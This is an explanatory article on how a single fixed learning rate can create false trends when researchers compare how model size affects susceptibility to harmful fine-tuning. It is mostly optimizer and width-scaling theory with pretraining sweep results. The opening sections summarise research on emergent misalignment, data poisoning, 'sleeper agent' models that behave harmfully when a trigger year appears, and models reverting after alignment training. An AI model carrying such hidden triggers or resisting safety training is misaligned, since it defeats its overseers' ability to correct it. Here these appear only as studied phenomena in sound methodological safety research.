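# Fixed learning rates as a confound in comparing fine-tuning susceptibility across model sizes

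## How one learning rate for all models can create a false size trend

Fine-tuning is additional training that updates the weights of an existing language model, usually on a far smaller and narrower dataset than the original training. It can change the model's behavior well beyond the task in the data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Researchers call such broad harmful behavior after narrow fine-tuning emergent misalignment.

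Susceptibility is how much a given amount of fine-tuning changes a safety-relevant behavior. Whether it grows with model size matters because developers keep building larger models. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports that larger models learn harmful behavior from fine-tuning faster, based on 24 open-weight models all fine-tuned with the same learning rate. Researchers have also reported that larger models retain trained behavior longer. Bowen and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave harmfully only when a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt. Safety training removed this behavior less effectively from larger models. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) describes a related tendency, which it calls elasticity, for models to return toward what they learned in pretraining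 when trained further. It reports that this effect strengthens with model size.

Both claims rest on giving models of different sizes the same training and comparing the results. If the same learning rate has a stronger effect on a large model than on a small one, the training is not equivalent, and some or all of the size trend may come from the choice of learning rate.

### Learning rates, Adam and width

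Training runs in steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, the direction and the rate at which the loss (the model's error on those examples) would change if that weight changed. The learning rate sets how far the step then moves the weights. In plain gradient descent, with a weight p, its gradient g and a learning rate η, the rule is

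p ← p − η · g

so the movement is proportional to the gradient. A weight with a gradient of 10 moves ten thousand times as far as a weight with a gradient of 0.001.

Language-model fine-tuning mostly relies on a different rule, Adam, or its close variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the gradient and v for the square of the gradient, and divides one by the square root of the other:

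p ← p − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction that matters mainly in the first few steps, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba, who introduced the method in *Adam* (2014), point out that multiplying every gradient by a constant c leaves the step unchanged, because it multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by c. The division also makes the learning rate an approximate ceiling on how far any weight moves in one step. At a learning rate of 0.00002 (2e-5), a steady gradient of 10 and a steady gradient of 0.001 both move their weights by about 0.00002. Steps get smaller when the gradients of successive batches differ in sign, because m then averages toward zero and v does not.

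Adam is useful because it copes with losses that are steeper in some directions than in others. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) runs plain gradient descent and Adam for 30 steps on a loss shaped like a narrow valley. Plain gradient descent bounces between the steep walls and barely advances along the floor, while Adam rescales each direction separately and gets further down. This rescaling also affects comparisons of model sizes. A model with smaller gradients takes smaller steps under plain gradient descent, but Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the size of its gradient or the matrix it belongs to.

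Larger models in a family usually have more width as well as more layers. Width, or hidden size, is the number of coordinates in the vector that a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) passes from layer to layer. Each output of a layer sums over the coordinates of its input, so equal small changes to all the weights can add up to a bigger change in the output of a wider model. Two models with the same learning rate in their configuration files can therefore have different effective learning rates, meaning that a step changes their weights or outputs by different amounts relative to their size.

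Many of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. A matrix W becomes W + γBA, where γ is a constant and the matrices B and A together hold far fewer numbers than W. The rank of the addition determines how many. The learning rate scales the updates to A and B.

Researchers usually look for a good learning rate with a learning-rate sweep, in which they repeat the same training at several rates and compare the results. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 09*, a guide from an AI company that offers a fine-tuning service, sets up a small sweep of six runs, combining three learning rates (0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001) with two LoRA ranks. If the rate is too low, the model learns less from the data than it could, and if it is too high, training diverges and the loss climbs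 after its initial fall. The rate with the lowest final loss is the loss-optimal learning rate for that model, dataset and run length. A scale-adjusted sweep repeats the sweep for each model size, or centers it on a rate predicted for that size. A fixed learning rate is the same for every model in the comparison, even if it decays during each run.

### Two conditions for a false trend

A confound is a factor that varies together with the one under study and could produce the observed effect by itself. In comparisons of fine-tuning methods, one such factor is how well the learning rate suits each method. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. According to Thinking Machines, people who switch to LoRA often keep their old rate and conclude that LoRA works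 poorly. They have compared full fine-tuning near its best rate with LoRA at about a tenth of its best rate. Thinking Machines swept the learning rate for every condition in its own study to rule this out.

For model size, a fixed learning rate can create a false trend when two conditions hold together:

- The same learning rate acts with different strength on models of different sizes.
- The safety measure depends on that strength.

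Suppose three models have widths of 1024, 2048 and 4096, and the harm they show after fine-tuning depends only on the learning rate multiplied by the width. Size itself then makes no difference to their susceptibility.

| Width (invented example) | Harm at a fixed rate of 2e-5 | Adjusted rate | Harm at the adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 | 20% | 4e-5 | 50% |
| 2048 | 50% | 2e-5 | 50% |
| 4096 | 80% | 1e-5 | 50% |

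At the fixed rate, the product of rate and width doubles from each model to the next, and harm rises from 20% to 80%. Someone who saw only that column would conclude that larger models are much more susceptible. Halving the rate whenever the width doubles keeps the product at about 0.041, and the trend disappears. More data or more random seeds at 2e-5 would not have exposed the problem, because the 20%, 50% and 80% results are all reproducible.

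Real models will not follow such a simple rule, but there is reason to take the first condition seriously. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) develops a theory of how the best learning rate should change with width and LoRA rank. The rule of thumb in Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters* lowers the recommended rate steeply with width for Llama models but hardly at all for Qwen models. A fixed rate might therefore distort a comparison within one family and have little effect in another.

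The second condition has more direct support from safety experiments. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and scored its answers for alignment from 0 to 10. They measured misalignment as the gap in score between this model and one fine-tuned on secure code. At 0.03 times the default learning rate, the gap fell 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. The result comes from one model and one reduced rate, but it shows that equal learning of the task across models does not establish that they all received an equally strong dose with respect to safety.

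Research on defenses against harmful fine-tuning supports this. In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (2023), a larger learning rate made harmful behavior appear earlier in training, though the test used only 20 examples for harmfulness. *Antibody* (2026) compares two defenses across a range of learning rates. Harmfulness rose rapidly with the learning rate under Booster, the older defense, but under Antibody it stayed low until the rate reached 1e-4, then began to climb significantly. So the second condition can hold over one range of learning rates and fail over another. With Antibody, a fixed rate below 1e-4 could affect wide models more and still produce little or no trend in measured harm.

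Other settings matter too, and the learning rate may have some of its effect through them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models and finds that every parameter it varied affected the safety measurements, often substantially. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) finds that misalignment usually rises as training loss falls, and that changing the learning schedule made little difference beyond that. If this holds generally, a fixed learning rate distorts size comparisons mainly by bringing models of different sizes to different points on their loss curves. The distortion would be smaller in runs long enough for every model's loss to level off.

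### Which way the bias points

If the best learning rate falls with width, a fixed rate is higher relative to the best rate for a large model than for a small one, so the large model gets the stronger treatment. As long as stronger treatment means more measured harm, this makes large models look more susceptible than they are, as in the invented table.

But harm stops rising once training is strong enough to damage the model itself. *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* also reports that a higher learning rate made training unstable and left the model worse at following instructions. A damaged model may produce text too garbled to count as harmful, and common scoring methods will then rate the model as fairly safe. For example, Betley and colleagues use a second automated judge to filter out incoherent answers, and Bowen and colleagues use a harmfulness score that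 depends on answers being specific and convincing.

Raising the fixed rate to 8e-5 gives the narrowest of the three invented models the same product of rate and width that produced 80% harm before. If the two wider models are now past the breaking point and their measured harm drops to 40% and 10%, size would seem to protect against harmful fine-tuning, even though the models and data are the same.

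Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, found a similar rise and fall when varying LoRA rank rather than learning rate. Cundy fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512. As rank increased, loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily, while misalignment peaked at around rank 50 and then declined. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Cundy names this filter as a confound, because models with lower loss more often answered in code snippets, which the judge tended to mark as incoherent. The evidence is thin, since the overall misalignment rate was only about 2% and most of the effect came from two questions. Still, it shows how a coherence filter can lower measured misalignment even as the model fits the harmful data better.

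The best learning rate doesn't necessarily fall with model size. In the reference results in Thinking Machines' tutorial, the best rate was 4e-4 for a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 1e-3 for a 120-billion-parameter one. This is weak evidence, because each sweep had only three or four runs and the differences in loss were tiny. But if the best rate rises with size, a fixed rate undertrains the large models relative to the small ones and can hide a real increase in susceptibility.

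Claims about persistence need a separate analysis because the treatment is now the training meant to remove a behavior. If a fixed learning rate acts more strongly on large models, it should remove the behavior from them faster, so a finding that they keep it longer would be stronger than it looks. But these experiments often have two stages, one that plants the behavior and one that tries to remove it. A fixed rate in the planting stage may embed the behavior more deeply in large models, which would make them keep it longer. Which effect is larger depends on the learning rates and lengths of both stages.

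## Why the same learning rate moves a wider network further in theory

A single linear layer, the basic component of a transformer, is enough to show why a fixed learning rate should, in theory, have a larger effect on wider models.

### One Adam step in one layer

A linear layer takes n inputs and computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of them:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In most layers of a transformer, n is the hidden size or a multiple of it. Suppose that each input has a size of about 1 at every width. This is a reasonable starting point, because transformers contain normalization layers that hold the inputs of many other layers near a constant size. Adam moves every weight up or down by roughly the learning rate η, so one step changes the output by

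Δy = ± ηx₁ ± ηx₂ ± … ± ηxₙ

The size of this sum depends on the signs of its terms. If every weight rises where its input is positive and falls where its input is negative, the update is aligned with the input, and all n terms push the output the same way and add up to about η · n. If the signs of the weight changes are unrelated to the signs of the inputs, most of the terms cancel. The sum then behaves like the gap between heads and tails in n coin tosses, which is typically around √n, so the output changes by about η · √n.

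| At a learning rate of 1e-5 | n = 2048 | n = 8192 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output change, aligned update (η · n) | 0.020 | 0.082 | 4 |
| Output change, unaligned update (η · √n) | 0.00045 | 0.00091 | 2 |
| Typical weight size (1/√n) | 0.022 | 0.011 | 1/2 |
| Weight change relative to weight size (η · √n) | 0.045% | 0.091% | 2 |

The last two rows concern the weights. Network designers usually start hidden-layer weights at random values of about 1/√n, so that a sum over n inputs comes out near 1. A wider layer therefore has smaller weights, and a step of 1e-5 is a larger fraction of each weight. Quadrupling the width doubles this relative change, whether or not the update aligns with the input.

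This accounts for a factor of two in the fourfold increase in the aligned case. The other factor of two comes from alignment, because the terms produced by the original random weights mostly cancel, while those of an aligned update add up. The effective learning rate therefore doubles when measured on the weights and quadruples when measured on the outputs. Pretraining also changes the size of the weights, so 1/√n is only a guide to their size in a released model. The output change from an aligned update depends only on the learning rate and the number and size of the inputs, not on the size of the weights.

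### Why updates tend to align with inputs

Alignment is a consequence of how the gradient works. For one training example, the gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is

gradient = δᵢ · xⱼ

where δᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with output i. All the weights that feed output i share the same δᵢ, so the signs of their gradients follow the signs of the inputs, or are all reversed. A step that depends only on these signs aligns perfectly with the example that produced it.

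Real training averages over many examples, and the trained model is then used on new ones, so alignment is only partial. The effect can still be proportional to n. Suppose the update pushes the output one way in 55% of the coordinates of a new input and the other way in 45%. The 10% surplus changes the output by about 0.1 · η · n, which is 0.0020 at a width of 2048 and 0.0082 at 8192. The increase is again fourfold, and both numbers are well above the unaligned values in the table. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of this argument. A sum of correlated terms has an average part that grows with n and a random part that grows with √n, so the average part dominates in wide layers unless the correlation is zero or shrinks as width grows.

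The scaling also depends on the optimizer. Adafactor, a relative of Adam, multiplies each update by the size of the existing weights. Its updates therefore shrink along with the weights in wider layers, and only alignment makes their relative effect grow with width. For fully aligned updates, Everett and colleagues derive a maximum stable learning rate for hidden layers that falls as 1/√n under Adafactor and as 1/n under Adam. This maximum also falls as 1/√n under plain gradient descent, because hidden-layer gradients shrink as the network gets wider.

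*On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (Xu, Li and Lu, 2026) derives the 1/n rule for Adam in another way. It starts from the largest output change an update could cause for any input of a given average size. If no weight moves by more than η, that maximum is η · n, so holding it constant means dividing the learning rate by n. This argument concerns the worst case, so it needs no assumption about alignment, which determines how close training comes to that worst case.

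The constant ε in Adam's denominator could offset part of the width effect by making a large model take smaller steps than its learning rate suggests. This constant is negligible only while gradients are much larger than ε. A weight whose typical gradient equals ε moves by only half the learning rate. Everett and colleagues cite measurements by Wortsman and colleagues in which gradient norms approached 1e-8, a common value of ε, in models with 1.2 billion parameters. But in their own experiments, Everett and colleagues saw no change in the performance of models with standard initialization or muP when they made ε smaller or removed it.

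### Standard parameterization and muP

Width affects a layer differently depending on whether the layer sums over n inputs, as hidden layers and the output layer do. The embedding layer instead turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector by looking up one row of a matrix, so an Adam step changes each coordinate of the vector by about η at any width.

Standard parameterization uses a global learning rate, meaning that all these layers within a model share one rate, whether or not other models in a comparison use the same one. Maximal-update parameterization, or muP, gives each kind of layer its own scaling rule. The table shows how each setting changes with width n, leaving out constants. A multiplier is a number that scales a layer's output and does not change during training.

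| Layer and setting | Standard parameterization | muP | muP without multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding: initial variance | 1 | 1/n | 1 |
| Embedding: multiplier | 1 | √n | 1 |
| Embedding: Adam learning rate | η | η/√n | η |
| Hidden: initial variance | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |
| Hidden: multiplier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden: Adam learning rate | η | η/n | η/n |
| Output: initial variance | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n² |
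| Output: multiplier | 1 | 1/√n | 1 |
| Output: Adam learning rate | η | η/√n | η/n |

The two muP columns describe the same network. In the output layer, for example, a weight of size 1/√n with a multiplier of 1/√n has the same effect as a weight of size 1/n (a variance of 1/n²) with no multiplier. The last column shows more clearly how muP differs from standard parameterization. muP starts the output weights smaller and divides the learning rates of the hidden and output layers by n. In practice, people apply these rules relative to a base width. If η was tuned at a width of 1024, the hidden layers of a model with a width of 4096 use a learning rate of η/4. In transformers, muP also divides attention scores by the size of each attention head instead of its square root.

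In *Tensor Programs IV* (2021), Yang and Hu found that under some parameterizations, an infinitely wide network's internal features don't change during training. They designed muP, initially for plain gradient descent, to make every layer's features change as much as possible without diverging. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues derived a version for Adam and used muP to find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

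A tiny network of width n, with output (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ) · x, illustrates the problem. Under standard parameterization, each u has a size of about 1 and each v a size of about 1/√n, so the sum starts with a size of about 1. One step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 1 adds θu to v and θv to u, where θ is a number whose size does not depend on width. The new sum contains the term θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²), which is about θ · n. This term is four times as large at a width of 8192 as at 2048, and at both widths it is much larger than the original sum. In muP, the learning rate for v is divided by n, which reduces the term to about θ.

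Transformers trained with Adam showed the same pattern. Yang and colleagues measured how much the output scores, attention scores and word embeddings changed during the first four steps. Under standard parameterization, the changes in the output and attention scores grew with width, while the changes in the word embeddings did not. Under muP, all three changes were similar in size across widths.

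So muP guarantees that, in wide networks, an update changes each layer's activations (the numbers the layer passes on) by an amount that hardly depends on width. Yang and colleagues argue that good learning rates should therefore carry over between widths, and later studies, such as *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024), have tested how well they do. Yang and colleagues exclude settings that control overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, from this claim because the right values depend on the amount of data as well as on the model. They also caution that their method may not be sufficient for fine-tuning on small datasets, which most of the safety experiments do.

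Lowering a global learning rate is an imperfect substitute for muP because the embedding layer needs no correction for width. When the width grows from 2048 to 8192, cutting the learning rate to a quarter keeps the aligned change in the hidden layers constant, but it also cuts the change in the embeddings to a quarter. A scale-adjusted sweep over one global rate is therefore always a compromise if the embeddings are being trained.

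### How much alignment is there really?

The theory behind muP assumes that updates align fully with the activations they act on, and that changes in the last hidden layer align with the initial weights of the output layer. Everett and colleagues questioned both assumptions and tested them by training tens of thousands of transformers at 14 widths, from 128 to 16,384, with up to 26.8 billion parameters.

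They measured alignment as an exponent, with 0.5 meaning none and 1 meaning that a layer's output grows in proportion to n. All layers started at 0.5, as expected for random weights. With Adam, the exponents then rose and fell during training, and differed between layers. In the feed-forward layers they never exceeded 0.8. In the output layer they peaked above 0.9 with muP, and between 0.7 and 0.8 with standard initialization. If an exponent of 0.8 applied to the updates themselves, quadrupling the width would raise the effect of a step about threefold, compared with twofold for no alignment and fourfold for full alignment.

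Everett and colleagues concluded that the older theory may be too conservative, ruling out some useful learning rates. They also challenged the idea that only muP allows a learning rate to carry over between widths. They kept standard initialization but gave each kind of layer its own learning rate, which was the same at every width for the embeddings and proportional to 1/n for the hidden and output layers. They still call this "standard parameterization" because they use the term for the initialization alone. After they also tuned a constant for each kind of layer, their largest model reached a loss of 2.572, compared with 2.590 for the best muP version. They argue that earlier comparisons favored muP by giving it per-layer rates and tuned constants while standard parameterization had neither.

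This matters less than it might seem for comparisons of model sizes. Both of these recipes divide the hidden-layer learning rate by n. Everett and colleagues found that, with this scaling, the best base rate was almost the same at every width, falling only as n^−0.05 with standard initialization and n^−0.06 in muP. When they used the rule for no alignment, which divides by √n, the best base rate still had to fall as roughly n^−0.6. Together, the two reductions divide the hidden-layer rate by slightly more than n. With the base rate tuned at each width, the two rules reached similar best losses. A comparison at a fixed learning rate applies neither the width rule nor the tuning.

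The measurements are also in dispute. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* that Everett and colleagues measured the alignment of the whole weight matrix with the whole input, which mixes the random initial weights with the updates. Haas and colleagues separated the two and found that the alignment between updates and inputs barely depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches. It declined during training at a similar pace in narrow and wide models. This supports the aligned row of the first table on how the effect grows with width, though not necessarily the row's exact values.

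### Why large learning rates work anyway

Standard parameterization works well in practice, and its best learning rates often fall only about as fast as 1/√n, where n is the network's width. This is puzzling if updates align. For plain gradient descent under standard parameterization, the older theory predicts that the output of a very wide network will blow up unless the learning rate falls at least as fast as 1/n. At 1/n, however, the internal features would stop changing, and the network would learn little. When the width quadruples, the older theory would allow only a quarter of the original rate, but the best rate in practice is often about half.

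Haas and colleagues attribute this to the loss function. Language models output a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, depends on these probabilities. The error signal sent back through the network is the difference between the predicted probability and the target, which can never exceed 1 for any token. If a logit grows from 10 to 100, the probability only gets closer to 1. With a squared-error loss on the raw scores and a target of 1, the same growth would raise the error from 9 to 99, and the next update would be larger still.

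Cross-entropy thus allows what Haas and colleagues call controlled divergence, in which logits grow with width but the rest of the network stays stable. For deep networks trained by plain gradient descent, they prove that there are three regimes:

| How the learning rate falls with width | Logits | Hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| As 1/n or faster | Stay bounded | Stable, but features hardly change in very wide networks |
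| More slowly than 1/n, down to 1/√n | Grow with width | Stable; at 1/√n, features change equally at all widths |
| More slowly than 1/√n | Grow with width | Blow up |

A fixed learning rate does not fall with width, which puts it in the bottom row. At the same rate, a wider model is therefore closer to instability. Fine-tuning at a fixed rate will not necessarily fail, because the theorem describes what happens as width grows without limit in networks trained from random weights. A small enough rate may cause no trouble at the widths people use.

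The limits are different with Adam. In experiments by Haas and colleagues, the best learning rate scaled roughly as 1/n for simple deep networks and about as 1/√n for GPT-style transformers. The transformer scaling moved toward 1/n when the researchers removed the trainable parameters of the normalization layers. Each of those parameters scales a single coordinate and involves no sum over n inputs, so, like the embeddings, they learn too slowly if the global rate falls as 1/n. The best global rate is a compromise between the rates that suit these parts and the hidden layers.

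A learning rate that works well at every width can still have different effects at different widths. At a global rate proportional to 1/√n, quadrupling the width still doubles the change that an aligned Adam step makes to a hidden layer's raw output, although normalization may absorb some of that. Haas and colleagues show that as logits grow with width in the controlled-divergence regime, networks also memorize training examples more sharply after a single update. They suggest that this could help explain why networks are often overconfident. Two models of different widths, each fine-tuned at its own loss-optimal learning rate, could therefore still differ in how strongly training has pushed their answers toward the examples.

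The same work explains part of the disagreement about per-layer learning rates. The final version by Haas and colleagues estimates that, with standard initialization, changes in the last hidden layer reach the logits with a strength of up to about 1 + √(n/d), where n is the width and d is the number of possible outputs. Everett and colleagues used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so this factor rises only from about 1.1 at their smallest width to 1.7 at their largest. For an image classifier with 10 classes and a width of 16,384, it is about 41. Learning rates carried over between widths in the language experiments but not in the image experiments by Haas and colleagues. Haas and colleagues expect the language result to fail too once the width is much larger than the vocabulary, and they still recommend muP's learning rates.

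### From pretraining to fine-tuning

All of this theory concerns networks that start from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, takes far fewer steps and uses much smaller learning rates. Chen and colleagues adapted the argument to fine-tuning, mostly for LoRA, where the scaling with width depends on how the two added matrices are initialized. They also prove that in full fine-tuning, the learning rate should scale as 1/n if an update is to change a layer's output by an amount that neither vanishes nor explodes as the width n grows.

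The proof follows the aligned case of the single layer. The gradient is the product of an output error and an input, so an update based on its sign changes each output by η times the sum of the absolute values of the inputs. That sum is proportional to the width n, so keeping the change constant requires a learning rate proportional to 1/n. A learning rate of 1e-5 at a width of 2048 would correspond to 2.5e-6 at 8192.

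The pretrained weights play almost no part in this argument. Chen and colleagues assume that the layer's original output has a bounded size, but the change caused by an update depends only on the inputs and the learning rate. The 1/n rule therefore does not require the weights to be random or to have a size of 1/√n, which makes it more relevant to released models than the theory of pretraining alone. It does rest on several simplifications:

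- Only one linear layer is trained, so its inputs stay the same throughout. In real full fine-tuning, every layer changes and each one alters the inputs of the next.
- The optimizer uses only the sign of the current gradient, which leaves out the smaller steps that Adam takes when gradients fluctuate.
- The loss comes from a single example, which makes the alignment perfect. With larger and more varied batches it is weaker, and if it also declined with width, the effect would grow more slowly than n.
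- The layer's inputs and the error signals at its outputs have sizes that do not depend on width. Released models of different sizes may violate this.
- The number of training steps does not grow with width. This fits most safety comparisons, which give every model the same amount of training.

The theorem also does not determine which learning rate gives the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues describe matching scaling rules as a necessary condition for carrying a learning rate from LoRA to full fine-tuning, and leave sufficient conditions to future work. Their experiments vary the LoRA rank within individual models, such as a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They did not compare several widths from one family, so their results support the rules for rank much more directly than the 1/n rule for width.

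Still, the theorem implies that in full fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, the hidden layers of a model four times as wide should change up to four times as much per step. The ratio could be lower if alignment is weak, if gradients fluctuate more in the larger model, or if ε shrinks its steps. These conditions would make the change equal at every width only by coincidence.

### Why muP does not fix comparisons of released models

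Pretraining with muP would not remove the problem. muP is meant to let one learning rate serve many widths, but it does this partly through the learning rates of individual layers. Those are settings of the training program and are not stored in the weights, so someone who downloads a muP-pretrained model and fine-tunes it with AdamW at one global rate has dropped that part of muP.

The scaling rules show what would happen. Suppose that a researcher fine-tunes two models at the same global learning rate, one four times as wide as the other, and that the updates align with their inputs. The change per step in the wider model, as a multiple of the change in the narrower one, would be:

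| Layer | Pretrained with standard parameterization | Pretrained with muP, multipliers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden | 4 | 4 |
| Output | 4 | 2 |

These values are calculated from the earlier table, not measured. muP's multipliers are part of the network, so they still scale the embedding and output layers during fine-tuning. Hidden layers have no such multiplier, so they are affected as much as those in a model that never used muP. If the developer folded the multipliers into the weights before release, the first column applies to both models.

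Many released models did not use muP. Everett and colleagues describe global learning rates as overwhelmingly dominant in practice, and Haas and colleagues call standard initialization with one global rate, tuned separately at each scale, the dominant practice for large models. One exception is Cerebras-GPT, whose developers used muP for models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Other developers do not say which parameterization they used, and a model family's good performance does not show that it used muP.

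Even an experimenter who restored muP's layer-by-layer rates for fine-tuning would have to choose a base rate for the new task. Yang and colleagues note that settings tuned for one family of models may not carry over to different data or tasks, so the pretraining rate offers little guidance. The larger models in a released family are also usually deeper as well as wider, but Everett and colleagues held depth constant and list its interaction with width, batch size and training length as an open problem. Dividing the hidden-layer rate by n would correct for the effect that the theory describes best, but only measurements on a real family of models can show whether that is enough to make the treatment equal across sizes.

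## What pretraining sweeps show about the best learning rate and size

Most measurements of how the best learning rate changes with model size come from pretraining. Researchers train models of several sizes from random weights and run a learning-rate sweep at each size. The sweeps also show how much a badly chosen rate raises the loss, but they do not measure safety-relevant behavior.

### Sweeps across width

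By 2024 several developers had used muP, but none had shown that the best learning rate stayed the same up to about 10 billion parameters. In *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, Lucas Lingle tested this with 12-layer transformers at widths of 128, 512, 2048 and 8192. They had between 2 million and 10 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and each trained on about 190 billion tokens. Lingle swept the base rate, which muP divides by the relative width to set the rate for hidden layers. On a coarse grid of three rates, each four times the last, a base rate of 0.016 gave the lowest loss at every width. On a finer grid with a factor of two between rates, 0.016 was still best for the two narrower models, but 0.031 was best for the two wider ones. This shift hardly affected performance, as the largest model reached a loss of 2.167 at 0.016 and 2.161 at 0.031.

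Even with a constant base rate, muP gave the hidden layers of wider models lower learning rates. At a width of 8192, it set their rate to 1/64 of the base rate. Even with the drift on the finer grid, the best hidden-layer rate fell by a factor of 32 between the narrowest and the widest model.

Lingle also trained 24-layer models under standard parameterization, with one global learning rate and a factor of two between the rates in the sweep:

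| Width | Best learning rate | Loss at the best rate | Loss at 0.0156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0156 | 3.706 | 3.706 |
| 512 | 0.0078 | 2.961 | 2.987 |
| 2048 | 0.00024 | 2.574 | 7.247 |

The learning rate that suited the narrowest model slightly hurt the middle one and ruined the widest. The best rate fell as width increased, but the size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The rate halved over the first fourfold increase in width and then fell by a factor of 32 over the second, which doesn't fit any simple scaling rule. Lingle used a single random seed, and at a width of 2048 the loss rose and fell irregularly between neighboring rates, so instability may have exaggerated the second drop.

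In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a steadier decline. They studied models that combine transformer blocks with state-space blocks, which process long texts with less computation. They trained seven architectures, including a pure transformer, at widths of 256, 512 and 1024, testing learning rates roughly a factor of three apart. Under standard parameterization, the best rate fell with width in all seven, from 0.003 to 0.001 to 0.0003 for the transformer and from 0.003 to 0.001 for four of the hybrids. Under muP, the best base rate was 1.0 in every case.

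Those runs lasted only 2,000 steps. In runs of three of the architectures for 20,000 steps on educational web pages, the best rate under standard parameterization again fell from 0.003 to 0.001. Wide models that reused the narrow model's rate ended with a loss 1.1% to 8.7% higher than at their own best rate. For Nemotron-H, a hybrid design from NVIDIA, the increase was 1.9% at a width of 1024, with either 16 or 32 layers. Under muP, reusing the narrow model's rate did not raise the loss, although a grid this coarse would miss a drift in the best rate as small as the one Lingle found.

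The range of usable learning rates also shrank as width increased. Under standard parameterization, training became unstable somewhere between 0.3 and 1.0 at a width of 128, but between 0.03 and 0.10 at a width of 2048. A rate that is high but usable for a narrow model can therefore make training unstable for a wide one.

Seo and colleagues also ran the usual check on muP, which compares the size of each layer's activations across widths. On the hybrids, every parameterization failed the check, including muP, whose best learning rate had not changed. Two models can therefore have the same loss-optimal learning rate even when their internal activations scale differently, so a shared optimum is weak evidence that training has affected the inside of both models equally.

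### Depth and the limits of coarse grids

With AdamW, depth seems to shift the best learning rate less than width does. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) reports learning rate sweeps of GPT-2 models at seven depths and one width. The best rate for shallow models, 0.004, made deeper models unstable, and the best rate for deeper models was slightly lower. The best rates for all seven depths were within a narrow range.

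Other optimizers behave differently. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) covers models trained with an optimizer called MuonH, with 8 to 24 layers and width proportional to depth. Without a correction for depth, the best learning rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008 as the models grew, in a sweep with steps of 0.002. Raising the rate from each model's optimum to 0.020 added 0.023 to the loss at 8 layers and 0.098 at 20 layers, partly because 0.020 is further above the deeper model's optimum. With a third optimizer, Scion, *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) found nearly the same best settings at widths from 384 to 1536. The loss was so flat near the optimum that it differed by only 0.03% between two neighboring settings in the largest model.

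A coarse grid can hide a real shift. *Depth Memory* (2026) includes sweeps of an ordinary transformer with 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.001 was the best of the tested rates for both. The losses at the neighboring rates tell a different story:

| Learning rate | Extra loss, 400 million parameters | Extra loss, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
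| 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.014 |

The smaller model did worse with a rate that was too low, and the larger model did worse with one that was too high. Fitting a parabola to each model's three losses puts the best learning rate near 0.0013 for the smaller model and 0.0009 for the larger one, about a third lower. However, the smaller model trained on 50 billion tokens and the larger one on 100 billion, so the difference in training length could also explain the drop.

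### Longer runs favor lower rates

Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, measured the effect of run length in more than 250 training runs. Their models had between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. For each size they started from the learning rate used for GPT-3, tried multiples of it from a quarter to four, and fitted a curve to the losses to locate the minimum. For most of the models they held the batch at about half a million tokens, so more tokens meant more steps. The best rates for the three smallest models were:

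| Training tokens | 50 million parameters | 125 million | 350 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 0.00154 | 0.00134 | 0.00070 |
| 100 billion | 0.00061 | 0.00066 | 0.00051 |
| 400 billion | 0.00021 | 0.00025 | 0.00024 |

At 25 billion tokens, the best learning rate for the largest of these models was less than half that for the smallest. At 400 billion tokens, it was slightly higher than that for the smallest. Someone who ran only the short experiments would conclude that the best rate falls steeply with size, but the long ones show almost no trend.

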